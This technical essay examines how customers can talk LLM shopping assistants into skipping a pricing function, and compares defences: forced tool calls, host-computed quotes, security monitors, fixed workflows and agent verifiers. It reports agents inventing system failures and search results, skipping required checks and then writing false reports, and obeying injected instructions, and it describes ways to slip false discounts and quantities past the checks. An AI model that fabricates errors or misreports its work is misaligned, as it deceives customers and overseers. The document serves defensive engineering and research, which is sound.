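A model that skips a lookup still has to tell the customer something. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, became interested in this after a test of a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o. When a user threatened that the agent's connection would die, it replied three times with what looked like a Python error, then went back to normal when the user offered a one-time code. The researchers concluded that the agent had made the errors up. The memory addresses in the errors support this, since they contain the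 letter w, which can't appear in a real address.

They then tested GPT-4o on a task it could not complete. It had to help a customer with billing, but the controller around it blocked the step that would have opened the billing data. The prompt had nine levels of pressure, which gradually removed honest ways out, such as admitting to being an AI or blaming company policy. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

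The agent invented no system failures in 360 turns at the four lowest levels. Instead, it mostly broke character, referred the customer elsewhere or revealed data it should have withheld. At level 5, where it had no data and could not break character, it blamed a slow hand-off to a "billing module" that its prompt never mentioned. In eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, four at level 5 and four at level 7, the agent invented failures in six. These appeared in 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7.

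The lookup is missing from the log because the controller blocked the call, not because the model chose to skip it. The setup also encouraged the model to invent an answer. The lower levels had already allowed plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of answer, and level 7 forbade the agent to take anything back and showed it fragments of error messages. Still, the study shows that a reply can hide a missing lookup well, since a customer who reads about a slow billing module cannot tell that no lookup took place.

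The researchers also tried giving the agent the real balance partway through. The agent used the real balance if it had not yet invented anything, used it only partly after one invention, and ignored it after two or more. These were six single trials on one older model, so the experiment needs repeating. If the pattern holds, a model that skips `build_quote` may keep using its own figure even if the host notices and supplies the correct total several messages later.

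Agents also cover up omissions when nothing blocks them and no one is attacking them. *HANDBOOK.md* describes agents that skip a required check, continue as if it had passed, and then write detailed, well-organised reports that are wrong.

### Why high benchmark scores don't settle the question

Recent models look close to perfect on ordinary tests of tool use. Czapla (2026) notes in *The unauthorized tool call problem* that GPT-4o scored only 20% on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, while the best reported scores had reached 95% or 98.7% by February 2026. The article is about an error that such scores miss. Claude Opus 4.6 called a function that the developer had never given it, after a user's message implied that the model had access.

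One reason for the gap is that the benchmark's customers are cooperative. They may want something against the rules, but they don't plan a deception around the company's policy. Leaving out such deception makes a large difference in GPT-4o's airline results, where CRAFT succeeded far more often than the ordinary customer.

A high average success rate can also hide unreliable behaviour. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks four times with honest customers. GPT-5.4 succeeded all four times on 46% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%. Kang and colleagues also tried adversarial messages, but mainly to test a separate verifier.

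τ²-bench also misses some skipped lookups because it mostly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. An agent can skip a required lookup, guess correctly and pass. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in tasks agents passed, 25.4% of the changes they made in the airline set and 47.6% in the retail set lacked at least one lookup that the policy required beforehand. The telecoms figure was zero, but the measure did not work properly there.

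In a retail task described in *The Verifier Tax* (2026), an agent running on gpt-oss-20b received the maximum score even though its customer lookup verified nothing. When a customer was reluctant to give personal details, the agent searched for a "John Doe" with a made-up postcode. The function accepted it, and the agent completed the task on the account. A log would show the required lookup, so a search for missing calls would find nothing wrong.

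Final-state scoring catches an omission when the skipped function would have left a record. *Veritas* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench's banking tasks, in which the agent must log that it has verified the customer. When the researchers removed that call from a successful run, the official scorer rejected the edited run because the database had no record of the verification. A scorer written by a coding agent accepted the edited run because the conversation still mentioned a date of birth.

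`build_quote` only reads a price list and does a calculation, so it leaves no such record. A scorer that inspects the database could not detect whether the assistant called the function or did the calculation itself, unless a wrong total later ended up in an order.

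## Forcing the call through the model's interface

A developer can prevent a skipped call by making the call mandatory. The main commercial APIs have a setting that requires a function call, so the model has to call `build_quote` even if a customer argues for 80% off. This removes the first condition for the attack, that the call is optional, but leaves the other three in place. Some of the newest models no longer accept the setting.

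### The tool-choice setting

Each time the host sends the conversation to the model, it can include a tool-choice setting. OpenAI's *Function calling*, Anthropic's *Define tools* and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* describe the same four options under different names.

| What the model may do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a function or reply in text (the default) | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
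| Call at least one function of its choice | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| Call one particular function | the function's name | `tool` and the function's name | `ANY` with one allowed name |
| Reply without calling a function | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

Google also offers `VALIDATED`, which allows either a function call or ordinary text, so despite its name it doesn't guarantee a call. A shop that wants every quote to go through `build_quote` needs the setting in the third row of the table.

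### How a provider can guarantee a call

An instruction in the system prompt raises the score of the marker that opens a function call, but a customer's message can lower it again. A forced call doesn't depend on that score. One way to guarantee the call is constrained generation, in which the software running the model rules out every token that doesn't fit a required format before picking the next one.

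The software first converts the format into a set of states, each with a list of the tokens that may come next. If $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the probability of choosing $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{m_t\,e^{z_t}}{\sum_u m_u\,e^{z_u}}$$

Gong and colleagues stopped function calls by lowering the marker's score, but if the marker is the only permitted token, its probability is 1 whatever its score.

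The same method can control the rest of the call. When the model reaches the quantity, for example, the software can permit only digits, but the model's scores still determine which digit it writes. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode that uses this method to make the arguments match the function's declared format. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls the method grammar-constrained sampling.

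Anthropic forces the call more simply. Its API writes the opening of the reply, and the model has to continue from there, so it can't write to the customer first, even if someone asks it to. Combining the `any` tool-choice setting with strict mode guarantees that the model makes a call and that the arguments have the right format.

A forced call can still fail if, for example, the reply reaches its length limit before the call is complete. Google's *Function calling* tells developers to check why each reply ended, in case the model failed to produce a valid call. If it did fail, the shop's host should show an error, because falling through to the `else` branch would send the customer whatever the model wrote.

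### Models that don't accept forced calls

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists only `auto` and `none` as tool choice settings for those models, and the API rejects requests that try to force a call. The same is true of Claude Opus 5.5. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated, says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejects forced calls but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them.

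The restriction is recent for the Fable models, since Claude Fable 5 accepted all four options. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the loss of forced calls as a breaking change. The likely reason is that these models always reason before they reply. A forced call would skip that reasoning, according to *Claude Fable 5.1* in the documentation for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many providers' models.

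In Albert's tutorial, Claude Haiku 5.5 used 159 tokens to reason about one message and 73 about another when it could choose whether to call a function. When Albert forced a call on the same two messages, the model used no reasoning tokens. The conflict between reasoning and forced calls isn't inherent in constrained generation, because a provider could in principle let the model reason freely and apply the constraint only afterwards.

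OpenAI's guide, which uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples, lists forced calls without a similar restriction. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* shows `any` working with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends going back to `auto`, naming the function in an instruction, and turning on strict mode. But strict mode controls only the format of a call, not whether the model makes one, and the instruction is text that the customer's message may override. A developer who upgrades the shop's model will see the error at once, which is better than a silent failure, but following this advice removes the error by making the pricing call optional again. The same can happen to a shop that wrote its code for OpenAI's API and uses LiteLLM to reach Claude, because LiteLLM translates OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`.

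Albert also suggests structured output, which requires the whole reply to follow a fixed format. The shop could ask for a reply containing only an item and a quantity, then pass both to `build_quote` itself. That would have much the same effect as a forced call.

### What a forced pricing call leaves open

If the host forces a call to `build_quote`, the customer's story about a manager's approval can't prevent it. The story may still lead the model to put 80% in the discount field. The function caps the discount at 10% without detecting that the argument is false, and returns £388.80. The price without a discount would be £432, so a customer entitled to no discount saves £43.20.

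A false quantity could cost more. The customer might ask for a quote for one item, £129.60 with the 10% discount, and then agree to buy three. If the model passes a quantity of 3 and a total of £129.60 to `place_order`, the shop loses £259.20 even though the pricing function ran. Strict mode wouldn't help, because both numbers have the right format.

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the code already has. Its example is a refund function that takes no arguments, because the application supplies the order number. The shop could likewise take the item and quantity from the customer's basket and the discount from their account, leaving no arguments for the customer to influence. The host still needs to validate any arguments the model supplies.

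Requiring the model to call some function is much weaker than requiring it to call a particular one. Albert built a text-messaging assistant with two functions, one to message the user and one to look up a customer. With `any`, the assistant answered a greeting, and even gibberish, by calling the messaging function. If a shop's assistant worked this way, a customer could get it to text the figure £86.40, and the log would show that the model had called a function every time. Prakash's clarifying question leaves the same gap.

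Naming the function closes that gap but may not prevent additional calls. Albert forced Claude Haiku 5.5 to call a function that records a tweet's sentiment, then gave it a tweet about adopting two more cats. The model called that function and, in the same reply, a calculator. In the shop, the second call could be `place_order`, with a total that the model wrote before `build_quote` returned. Anthropic and OpenAI offer a separate setting that limits the model to one call per reply.

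After the pricing function returns, the host has to let the model write text to answer the customer. The model could then report £86.40 even though the function returned £388.80, just as the agent in Rodríguez and colleagues' small test sometimes ignored the real balance. The host can avoid this problem by displaying the total from the function's result instead of the model's sentence.

Forced calls are also a poor fit for ordinary conversation. When Albert sent an excited message about a home-cooked meal, the model replied warmly and asked what the dish was. With the sentiment function forced, it returned three scores instead. A shop assistant that has to call `build_quote` on every turn would call it even for a question about opening hours, probably with a made-up item and quantity.

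The same problem affects genuine but incomplete pricing questions. If a customer asks for a price without giving a quantity, the assistant should ask for one, but a forced call doesn't allow that. Anthropic warns that its Haiku models may infer missing arguments. Haiku 5.5 is the current Claude model that accepts forced calls, so a shop using it would have to check that the customer had actually given a quantity.

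### When a fixed output format blocks the call

Constrained generation can also prevent a function call. Suppose the shop wants every reply in JSON, so that the checkout can read the total from a named field instead of searching the text for a pound sign. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, a June 2026 study from Focus Technology, shows how that requirement can stop the model from making the pricing call, even without an attacker.

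The researchers' agent, which analysed enquiries from foreign buyers, never called its search functions while a fixed output format was on, but called them again when they turned the format off. To investigate, they gave seven models an enquiry about LED strip lights and told them to search the web for the buyer and look up industry standards. The models had the same functions in both conditions, but could reply in any format in one and had to use a fixed JSON format in the other. The researchers ran each condition five times per model.

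Every model made calls in every run when given only the functions, but six of the seven made none once the fixed format was added. The six were open models with 20 to 397 billion parameters: four from the Qwen family, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The seventh, the commercial model GPT-5.4-mini, kept making calls. In a control with the format but no functions, the models followed the format in nearly every run.

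The replies would have passed a check of their format alone. gpt-oss-20b tended to return empty lists, while the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote simulated search results. In the shop, the equivalent would be a valid `total` field containing a price the model had made up.

The researchers traced the cause through SGLang, one of two programs they used to run the open models. SGLang converts the JSON format into states and permitted tokens, as described above. A JSON reply of this kind must start with an opening brace, but a Qwen function call starts with a marker that begins with an angle bracket. SGLang therefore sets $m_t$ to 0 for the marker, so the model can't produce it, however high the marker's score.

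This explains why the other remedies failed. Stronger instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, and training on up to 6,000 examples, could change only the scores. A simpler format with one to three fields blocked the calls just as completely as one with more than 20. Even setting tool choice to `required` produced no calls. The output format took precedence, though the study doesn't trace how the software handled the two conflicting requirements.

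The researchers repeated the test on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a second program, vLLM, and again saw no calls. They take the matching results as evidence that the problem lies mainly in the model's behaviour. However, the study's appendix shows that both programs used the same library, xgrammar, to enforce the format, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the software is responsible. The trace through SGLang is better evidence, and it suggests that the software is responsible.

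They also propose that the models prioritize the format over taking action, a hypothesis they call Constraint Priority Inversion. Their evidence is that some replies included a field marking a search as needed, but no search took place. A model that was about to search would produce the same reply if the software had blocked the marker, so the extra hypothesis isn't necessary.

The main comparison used a single enquiry, although more than 200 further queries to the 35-billion-parameter model gave the same result. The researchers inspected only Qwen's marker, but a JSON-only format would probably also block the different markers that the other open models use.

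A fixed format doesn't have to block function calls. GPT-5.4-mini may use a format that permits both function calls and formatted replies, though the researchers could not inspect it. Google's Gemini 3 models can either call a function or reply in the required format. Such a model can make the pricing call, but it doesn't have to.

The researchers split the work into two requests. The model first gets its functions with no fixed format, then gets the function results and the fixed format but can't make calls. In their production agent, this raised the share of sessions with a call from 0% to 100%, and every reply still followed the format. The split required an extra model request and a longer prompt. An attacker could still suppress the call during the first request, so the shop would also need to force `build_quote` there.

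### Deciding which turns are about price

These results support a host that forces the call only when the customer wants a price:

```
if pricing_turn(user_message, history):
    reply = model(messages, force build_quote, one call only)
    if reply has no complete call: show an error and stop
    result = build_quote(arguments in reply)
    add reply and result to messages
    answer = model(messages, no calls allowed)
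    show answer, with the total copied from result
else:
    run the ordinary loop
```

Changing the tool-choice setting between requests can add a small cost. Anthropic's prompt caching stores the processed conversation for reuse, but changing this setting makes the API process the messages again. OpenAI has an option that limits the model to some of its functions without losing the saving from caching.

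The larger problem is that `pricing_turn` may miss a request for a price. The ordinary loop then handles the message, and the model can skip the call. A second model could classify each message, with constrained generation limiting its answer to "pricing" or "other", but the customer's words would still influence its choice. A classifier might well have labelled the British customer's opening questions about maths as "other".

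A separate classifier would still be harder to manipulate than the sales assistant in some ways, because its only task is to choose a label, not to please the customer. The shop can also tell it to choose "pricing" when in doubt, since an unnecessary quote does much less harm than a false one, but that would bring back some of the awkward forced calls on ordinary questions.

A keyword rule doesn't follow instructions in the prompt, so an injection can't talk it out of firing, but it is easy to avoid. For example, a rule that looks for prices, discounts or numbers with a pound sign would miss a customer who asks for "the same deal as last time" on three items.

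The safest signal is one that doesn't depend on the customer's wording, such as a click on a "get a quote" button or the start of checkout. But by then the host usually has the item and quantity, so it can run `build_quote` itself without a function call from the model.

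## Running the business logic whether or not the model asks for it

A shop can also have the host run `build_quote` itself whenever a customer wants a price, instead of relying on the model to call it. The model then only works out which product the customer means and how many they want from requests like "three of the blue ones, please", which ordinary code does badly. A customer can still convince the model that a manager has approved 80% off, but this doesn't change the price because the host doesn't take discounts from the model.

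### A quote that the host computes

In outline, the host handles a message like this:

```
 1  fields = model(messages, format: wants_price, item, quantity)
 2  if not fields.wants_price: show model(messages) and stop
 3  item = catalogue.find(fields.item), or ask which item
 4  quantity = fields.quantity if a whole number from 1 to 50, or ask how many
 5  discount = account_discount(logged_in_customer)
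 6  total = build_quote(item, quantity, discount)
 7  quote = save_quote(logged_in_customer, item, quantity, total)
 8  show "{quantity} x {item}: {total}" and an order button for this quote
```

When the customer presses the button, the checkout code takes over:

```
 9  quote = find_quote(number sent by the button)
10  refuse if there is no such quote or it belongs to someone else
11  total = build_quote(quote.item, quote.quantity, account_discount(logged_in_customer))
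12  if total is not quote.total: show the new total and ask again
13  charge total and send quote.quantity of quote.item
```

Line 1 requires the model to reply in a fixed format with three fields. Such a format stopped most of the models in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* from calling functions, but that doesn't matter here because the host doesn't need a call. Lines 3 and 4 check the fields like entries in a web form, rejecting an unknown product or a quantity of minus one. Line 5 reads the discount from the customer's account, and line 6 applies the shop's rules. A customer with no discount on the account gets a total of £432 for three items, whatever the conversation contains.

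Line 7 makes a record the customer can't edit, and line 8 copies the total from it. Line 11 recalculates the price in case the price list has changed since the quote. Line 12 keeps the shop from charging an amount the customer hasn't seen.

A developer in a hurry might simplify several of these lines. The table shows what the customer from the running example, who wants three items and isn't entitled to a discount, could gain from each shortcut.

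| Shortcut | What the customer can get |
|---|---|
| The model fills in the discount in line 5 | Three items for £388.80, because `build_quote` allows up to 10% |
| The host shows the model's own sentence in line 8 | A written price of £86.40, though checkout charges £432 |
| The model passes the total to checkout | Three items for £86.40 |
| The warehouse takes the quantity from the chat in line 13 | Three items for £144, the price of one |
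| Checkout charges the saved total and skips line 11 | An old price, from a quote the customer has kept |

The fourth shortcut is easy to miss because the pricing code runs correctly and the charge matches a genuine quote. The shop still loses £288 because only the price comes from the saved quote, and the delivery has to come from it too.

With every line in place, the customer can still give false values for the fields, but only gets an accurate quote for the wrong goods. Line 2 is weaker, because the model can misjudge whether a message is about price, just as `pricing_turn` could. If it misses a price question, the host shows whatever the model writes, which could be £86.40, although the checkout still charges £432. The host could hold back any reply in this branch that contains a pound sign, but the customer might then ask for the amount in words.

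False prices can also reach the shop through its staff, as happened when the British shop's customer typed the invented discount code into the order comments. Fixing the price in code doesn't help an employee who reads the comment decide whether to honour it, so staff need to see the saved quote next to the order.

### Looking up the record

Checkout takes only a quote number from the customer's side and finds everything else in the shop's records. The same design protects other steps that depend on an earlier one. The booking service in the Varda example required a transaction number but never looked it up, so an invented number was enough. An order service that does look it up has more to check than whether the number exists:

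```
place_order(quote_number, payment_number):
    payment = payments.find(payment_number)
    refuse unless payment has gone through
        and payment.customer is the logged-in customer
        and payment.quote is quote_number
        and payment.amount is the total for that quote
        and no earlier order has used this payment
```

If the service checked only that the payment had gone through, a customer who once bought a £5 item could reuse that payment number to get anything in the shop. The other conditions tie the payment to this person, quote and amount, and the last one stops the customer from using it twice. The model can still pass the numbers between functions, because the service rejects wrong ones.

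`logged_in_customer` must come from the login session, because the user can try to change any customer number that passes through the model. Microsoft's engineers fixed this problem in their transaction search, where the model originally filled in four fields, including the user number. They removed that field from the format the model sees and gave the search function a second argument, which the application fills in from the login. Typing a different number no longer affects the search, because the function doesn't read the number from the model's output.

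The engineers recommend combining this with services that act only with the user's permissions. They say that the change only stops users from reaching other users' records, and that other injections need other defences. For example, it would not force a search to run if the model skipped it.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

A developer might instead rely on a good model and a firm system prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested a firm prompt on a similar problem. They built a concert-ticket assistant with a function that fetches event data from a web address chosen by the model. The attacks tried to make it fetch the server's internal addresses instead, including one that deletes a user's account. They ran each attack ten times on each of seven models.

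Without special instructions, five of the seven models made forbidden requests. Llama 3.3 70B made one in each of its 40 direct attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse any others. This stopped every direct attack on every model.

The stricter prompt worked less well when the attack came from a fake concert review, which claimed that the list of permitted addresses had grown. GPT-oss 120B obeyed the review in 5 of 10 trials without the stricter prompt and in none with it. Llama 3.3 obeyed it in 6 trials without the stricter prompt and in all 10 with it, possibly because a notice about extending a list sounds more plausible to a model that has just read the list. The numbers are rough because the ten trials took place in a single conversation, where each reply could affect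 the next. Claude's refusals, for instance, grew shorter with each repetition.

The newest models in the test were fairly safe with no extra rules, so a shop using one of them might never see this attack succeed. But it would be relying on the model supplier's training. Adding a stricter prompt can backfire, as it did with Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that a prompt is a useful guardrail but not a security boundary, and that checks in the application's own code matter most because they don't depend on the model complying. In their fix, the model asks for an event, and the application checks the event's identifier and builds the address itself. Similarly, in the shop, the model names an item and the host's code finds the price.

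OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security risks, now gives similar advice. It opens its 2026 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications by telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool the model. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking and 6,639 recorded incidents made up the other 25%, the first time the ranking had used such data.

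Prompt injection stayed in first place even though the databases contain few cases of it. OWASP says there are few cases because companies work so hard to block these attacks that few succeed. Some cases could also be missing, since a shop can't report a skipped call it never noticed.

Two other entries on the list describe the shop's problem more closely. Excessive agency, which covers systems with too much power to act on their own, rose to third place. Misinformation rose two places, and Help Net Security quotes the project leads' warning that model outputs now "authorize actions" as well as inform people. The false total that reaches `place_order` is an example of such an output. The leads add that a model with tools and memory also falls under OWASP's separate list for agents. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for such systems.

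The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, gives more concrete advice. It says downstream systems should decide whether an action is allowed and check every request against the security policy. For an app that posts to social media, it recommends putting the user's approval inside the function that publishes the post, so that nothing can be published without it. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, part of Google's guidance for app makers, also says back-end services should validate each request themselves.

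All this advice concerns actions that the model takes. It deals less directly with rules that the model never triggers, such as a discount cap in a pricing function that the model doesn't call.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied this difference long before language models could call functions. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can do nothing except stop it before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls work this way.

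A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid some bad event. Let $\sigma$ be a run of the program, meaning a sequence of steps, and let $P(\sigma)$ be true if the run obeys the rule. Write $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps. The rule is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\neg P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \neg P(\sigma[..i]\,\tau)$$

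Here $\tau$ is any continuation. The formula means that every run that breaks the rule has a beginning that no continuation can repair. The monitor needs such a beginning because it must determine when to stop the program using only the steps so far.

The rule "When a customer asks for a price, the pricing function must run" fails this test. Suppose a customer asks and the model replies with £86.40 without calling `build_quote`. If the conversation ends there, the run has broken the rule, but the model could still call the function in its next reply and satisfy it. Because this is true at every point in the conversation, the monitor never has grounds to step in. Stopping the program would only guarantee that the function doesn't run.

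Schneider's example is a seller who takes a customer's money. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service. It can't guarantee the service, because the seller can simply do nothing.

The shop can restate its rule as "no price leaves the host without a pricing result on record". Now the reply with £86.40 is itself the bad event. Once the customer has seen it, no later call can undo that, so the rule is a safety property. The monitor needs only a short program:

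```
when build_quote returns a total:   add the total to the record
when a reply contains an amount:    block it unless the amount is on record
at any other step:                  do nothing
```

A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the bad event. Schneider's example is a limit on how long a user may wait for a resource. A monitor can't enforce a limit in seconds because it can't stop time, but it can enforce a limit in program steps by halting the program. The shop's host controls what appears in the chat window, so it can block a reply, but it can't prevent a customer from typing an invented price into a comment box.

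The restated rule allows a host to block the false reply and show nothing, which leaves the customer without the price. For a shop, that is usually better than showing the false reply, because the shop may lose a sale but not £345.60, the difference between £432 and £86.40.

Two practical requirements in Schneider's paper cause more trouble. One is that the monitor must see every relevant step. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule covers only those its author has identified. A shop can send prices in chat replies, emails, spoken calls and order confirmations. A model can also write "a fifth of the usual price", which conveys a price without giving an amount.

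The simple monitor above would also pass a recorded amount quoted for the wrong goods. A customer could ask for a genuine quote for one item, which puts £144 on record, and then get the model to say that three items cost £144. To catch this, the record would have to tie each total to an item and a quantity, and the monitor would have to work out from the model's prose which goods the amount refers to. Line 8 of the host avoids the problem by building the whole sentence from the saved quote.

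A shop could tighten the rule until no trick works, for instance by blocking every reply that contains a number. Schneider notes that a stricter rule also enforces the original one but may forbid acceptable behaviour. With this rule, the assistant couldn't tell customers that the shop opens at 9. Payments are much easier to check, because the amount is a field in a request and code can compare it exactly with the quote. The strongest version for the shop is therefore to let no charge leave the host without a matching quote on record, and to use a looser check on the chat.

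The monitor must also be isolated, meaning the program can't alter it or its record. Only the pricing code should be able to write to the record. A record kept in the conversation history would fail, because the model reads a forged result there much as it reads a real one.

### Inserting the missing call

Schneider's monitor can only stop a program, but a host can do more. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress a step or insert one the program left out. They illustrate insertion with San Francisco's cable cars, where a passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and may board only once.

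When someone boards without showing a ticket, a monitor that can only stop people must either let them on, though they may never show one, or risk stopping an honest passenger who was about to. A monitor that can insert actions makes the passenger show the ticket to the driver at that moment. This does no harm if the passenger already has a ticket out or shows it again later, because showing a ticket twice means the same as showing it once.

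The same remedy works for the shop's pricing rule, which has the same form. When the customer asks for a price and the model is about to answer without a pricing result, the host runs `build_quote` and inserts the total. This is safe because an extra run of `build_quote` changes nothing. Lines 1 to 8 go further and insert the call every time, without waiting to see whether the model makes it.

Not every call is safe to repeat. If the host inserted a card payment and the customer then paid, the shop would have charged twice. Ligatti and colleagues address such cases using the example of a market where an agent takes apples and pays for them, in either order. Their monitor holds back the first half of the transaction until the other half arrives, then releases both. If the agent takes apples and doesn't pay at once, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction. The shop could similarly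 hold an order until the matching payment is on record.

The monitor must also be able to produce the step it inserts. Ligatti and colleagues give passwords and secret keys as examples of data that a monitor may not have. A host can work out a price from its own records once it knows the item and quantity, but it can't supply the one-time code that a bank sent to a customer's phone. For identity checks, it therefore has to wait for the customer or refuse.

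A monitor that can both suppress and insert steps can provably enforce any rule that applies to single runs, provided that the runs end. It holds back every step until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases the held steps together. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) drops the assumption that programs end and shows that such monitors can still enforce more than safety properties.

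The general method is of limited use to the shop. If the model never calls `build_quote`, a monitor that can only hold back steps will hold the reply indefinitely. No false price reaches the customer, but the customer gets an answer only if the host can insert the call. The method also has to delay output, which can change the meaning of an interactive program, according to the paper. Many chat assistants display a reply as the model writes it, but a host that checks prices has to collect the whole reply first, or the customer may read £86.40 before the check has finished.

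### Putting the order of steps in code

A single pricing call is easy to insert, but other business rules require several steps in order, such as getting consent, then checking identity, then moving money. In a fixed workflow, the code decides which step comes next, and the model only handles the language within each step. In the shop, the code would go from the saved quote to the customer's confirmation, then the payment, then the order, and the customer's messages could not make it skip a step.

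Some developers have adopted this design because models can be unreliable even without an attacker. Flutter's *Mode of interaction* (2026), part of the documentation for Google's app-building toolkit, describes a sample app that solves crosswords. The first version gave the model a function for updating a list of solved clues, to show the user its progress. The smaller of two models could not solve the puzzle this way. The larger one solved it but updated the list only once or twice, after long delays, and no prompt could make it update the list as it went. The developers instead had ordinary code loop through the clues and update the list after each one. They kept the model for reading the puzzle's image and solving the clues, tasks that are hard to program.

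This was a skipped call, as in the shop example, but the only effect on the user was an out-of-date progress display. The developers' rule of thumb is to write code wherever reasonable, because its results are predictable.

Moveo, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, recommends putting a fixed flow around the function for security and compliance. *From Prompt & Pray to "Tools & Pray"* (George, 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a bank transfer. The model may choose the right function but fail to verify the customer's identity with a one-time code. The fixed flow asks for consent, checks the code and then cancels the transfer.

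A companion article, *How Function Calling Works (and Where It Breaks)* (George, 2025), gives an example of a prompt rule that fails. The model must send a code before it sets up a payment plan "unless the user is verified", but it interprets "verified" too loosely and skips the code. A program would instead check a stored value that only the verification step can set. A model may also leave out the legal statement that debt collectors must include in their messages. The host can insert this statement itself, because the wording is fixed and repeating it does no harm.

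George's articles advertise Moveo's product and contain no measurements, and the crossword app is a demonstration, so neither source shows how much a fixed workflow reduces skipped steps in a working business. The argument for a fixed workflow is mainly logical, since the model can't skip an identity check that code runs before offering the next step.

A fixed workflow is less flexible than an agent that chooses its own steps. Suppose a customer who is about to pay writes, "Make it four, and send one to my sister." The agent might manage this, but the workflow can do so only if a developer has written a path for changing the quantity and another for splitting the delivery. Otherwise the customer has to start again or wait for a member of staff. Every new product or policy may also need new code, where an agent might need only an extra line in its prompt.

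Running the steps in a fixed order isn't enough if they don't all refer to the same person. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found support agents that verified one email address and then opened the account belonging to another. A fixed workflow could have the same flaw, so the code itself has to carry the verified identity from step to step.

A shop can keep more of the flexibility by letting the model choose the sequence of most steps and adding a check before the few that matter. `place_order` already does this by refusing an order without a saved quote and a matching payment. If the model calls it too early, it returns an error that names the missing record, and the model can fetch a quote and try again. The customer can discuss delivery, change the quantity and ask about opening hours in any order, but the shop sends nothing until the quote and matching payment are recorded.

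Gates suit rules that leave a record. They also help when a customer who can't pass the checks in one workflow may talk the model into starting another with weaker checks. For example, a refund workflow might ask for a one-time code while a complaints workflow, written by another team, can issue the same refund without one. If the check is inside the refund function, it applies to both workflows.

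## Checking the conversation for a missing call

A shop may prefer to let the assistant talk freely about prices rather than have the host write every quote. It can then add a verifier, a separate program or model that inspects the conversation or a proposed action before the action takes effect. Researchers have built many verifiers for agents, but most examine the function calls that a model proposes, so they have nothing to check when a customer has talked the model out of calling `build_quote`.

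### Verifiers that wait for a call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) protects agents against instructions planted in emails, web pages and other function results by trying to find out what caused each call. When the agent proposes a call, the system rewrites the outside text to remove anything that works as a command, then repeats that step with the same user request. If the agent proposes much the same call again, the user's request probably caused it, and the system lets it run. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the planted text probably caused it, and the system blocks it.

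In tests on four models, no fixed attack succeeded, and the agents did only about 3% worse on ordinary tasks. The second run roughly doubled token use. Attackers who knew the defence and kept refining their text against it succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences.

AttriGuard approves a reply if every call in it survives the second run. If $C$ is the set of calls in the reply, the condition is

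$$\forall c \in C:\ \text{survives}(c)$$

A reply that states a price of £86.40 and makes no function call has an empty $C$, so the condition holds automatically. In He and colleagues' model of an agent, such a reply ends the run. They also list text-only attacks as outside their aims.

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's planned actions before the agent commits to them. A model reads the user's request and writes limits on what the agent may do. For a request to plan a trip, the limits might allow the agent to use only travel services and pay only merchants. The agent then drafts several possible sequences of actions, and a verifier checks whether each one stays within the limits and whether the user's request calls for it. A transfer to a private individual would break the limit on payments.

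VIGIL's test set has 959 attacks that hide instructions in function descriptions, results and error messages. With VIGIL, about 8% to 12% of them succeeded, and agents completed more than twice as many tasks under attack as with defences that fix the plan in advance.

The limits restrict what the agent may do, so a plan that leaves out `build_quote` breaks none of them. VIGIL might make the skipped call more likely, because it rewrites function descriptions to remove commands. It does this to stop attacks like one in its tests, where a function description falsely tells the agent that it must run another function first. If a shop had used a description to tell the model to call `build_quote` before stating a price, the rewriting would probably remove that instruction too.

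### When the customer is the attacker

He and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the user's message, and Lin and colleagues derive their limits from it. Both approaches suit an assistant that reads its owner's email, where the user is the likely victim, but in the shop the user is the attacker. If the customer gets the model to call `place_order` with a total of £86.40, AttriGuard would probably let the call through, because the customer's own words caused it and the second run leaves those words in place.

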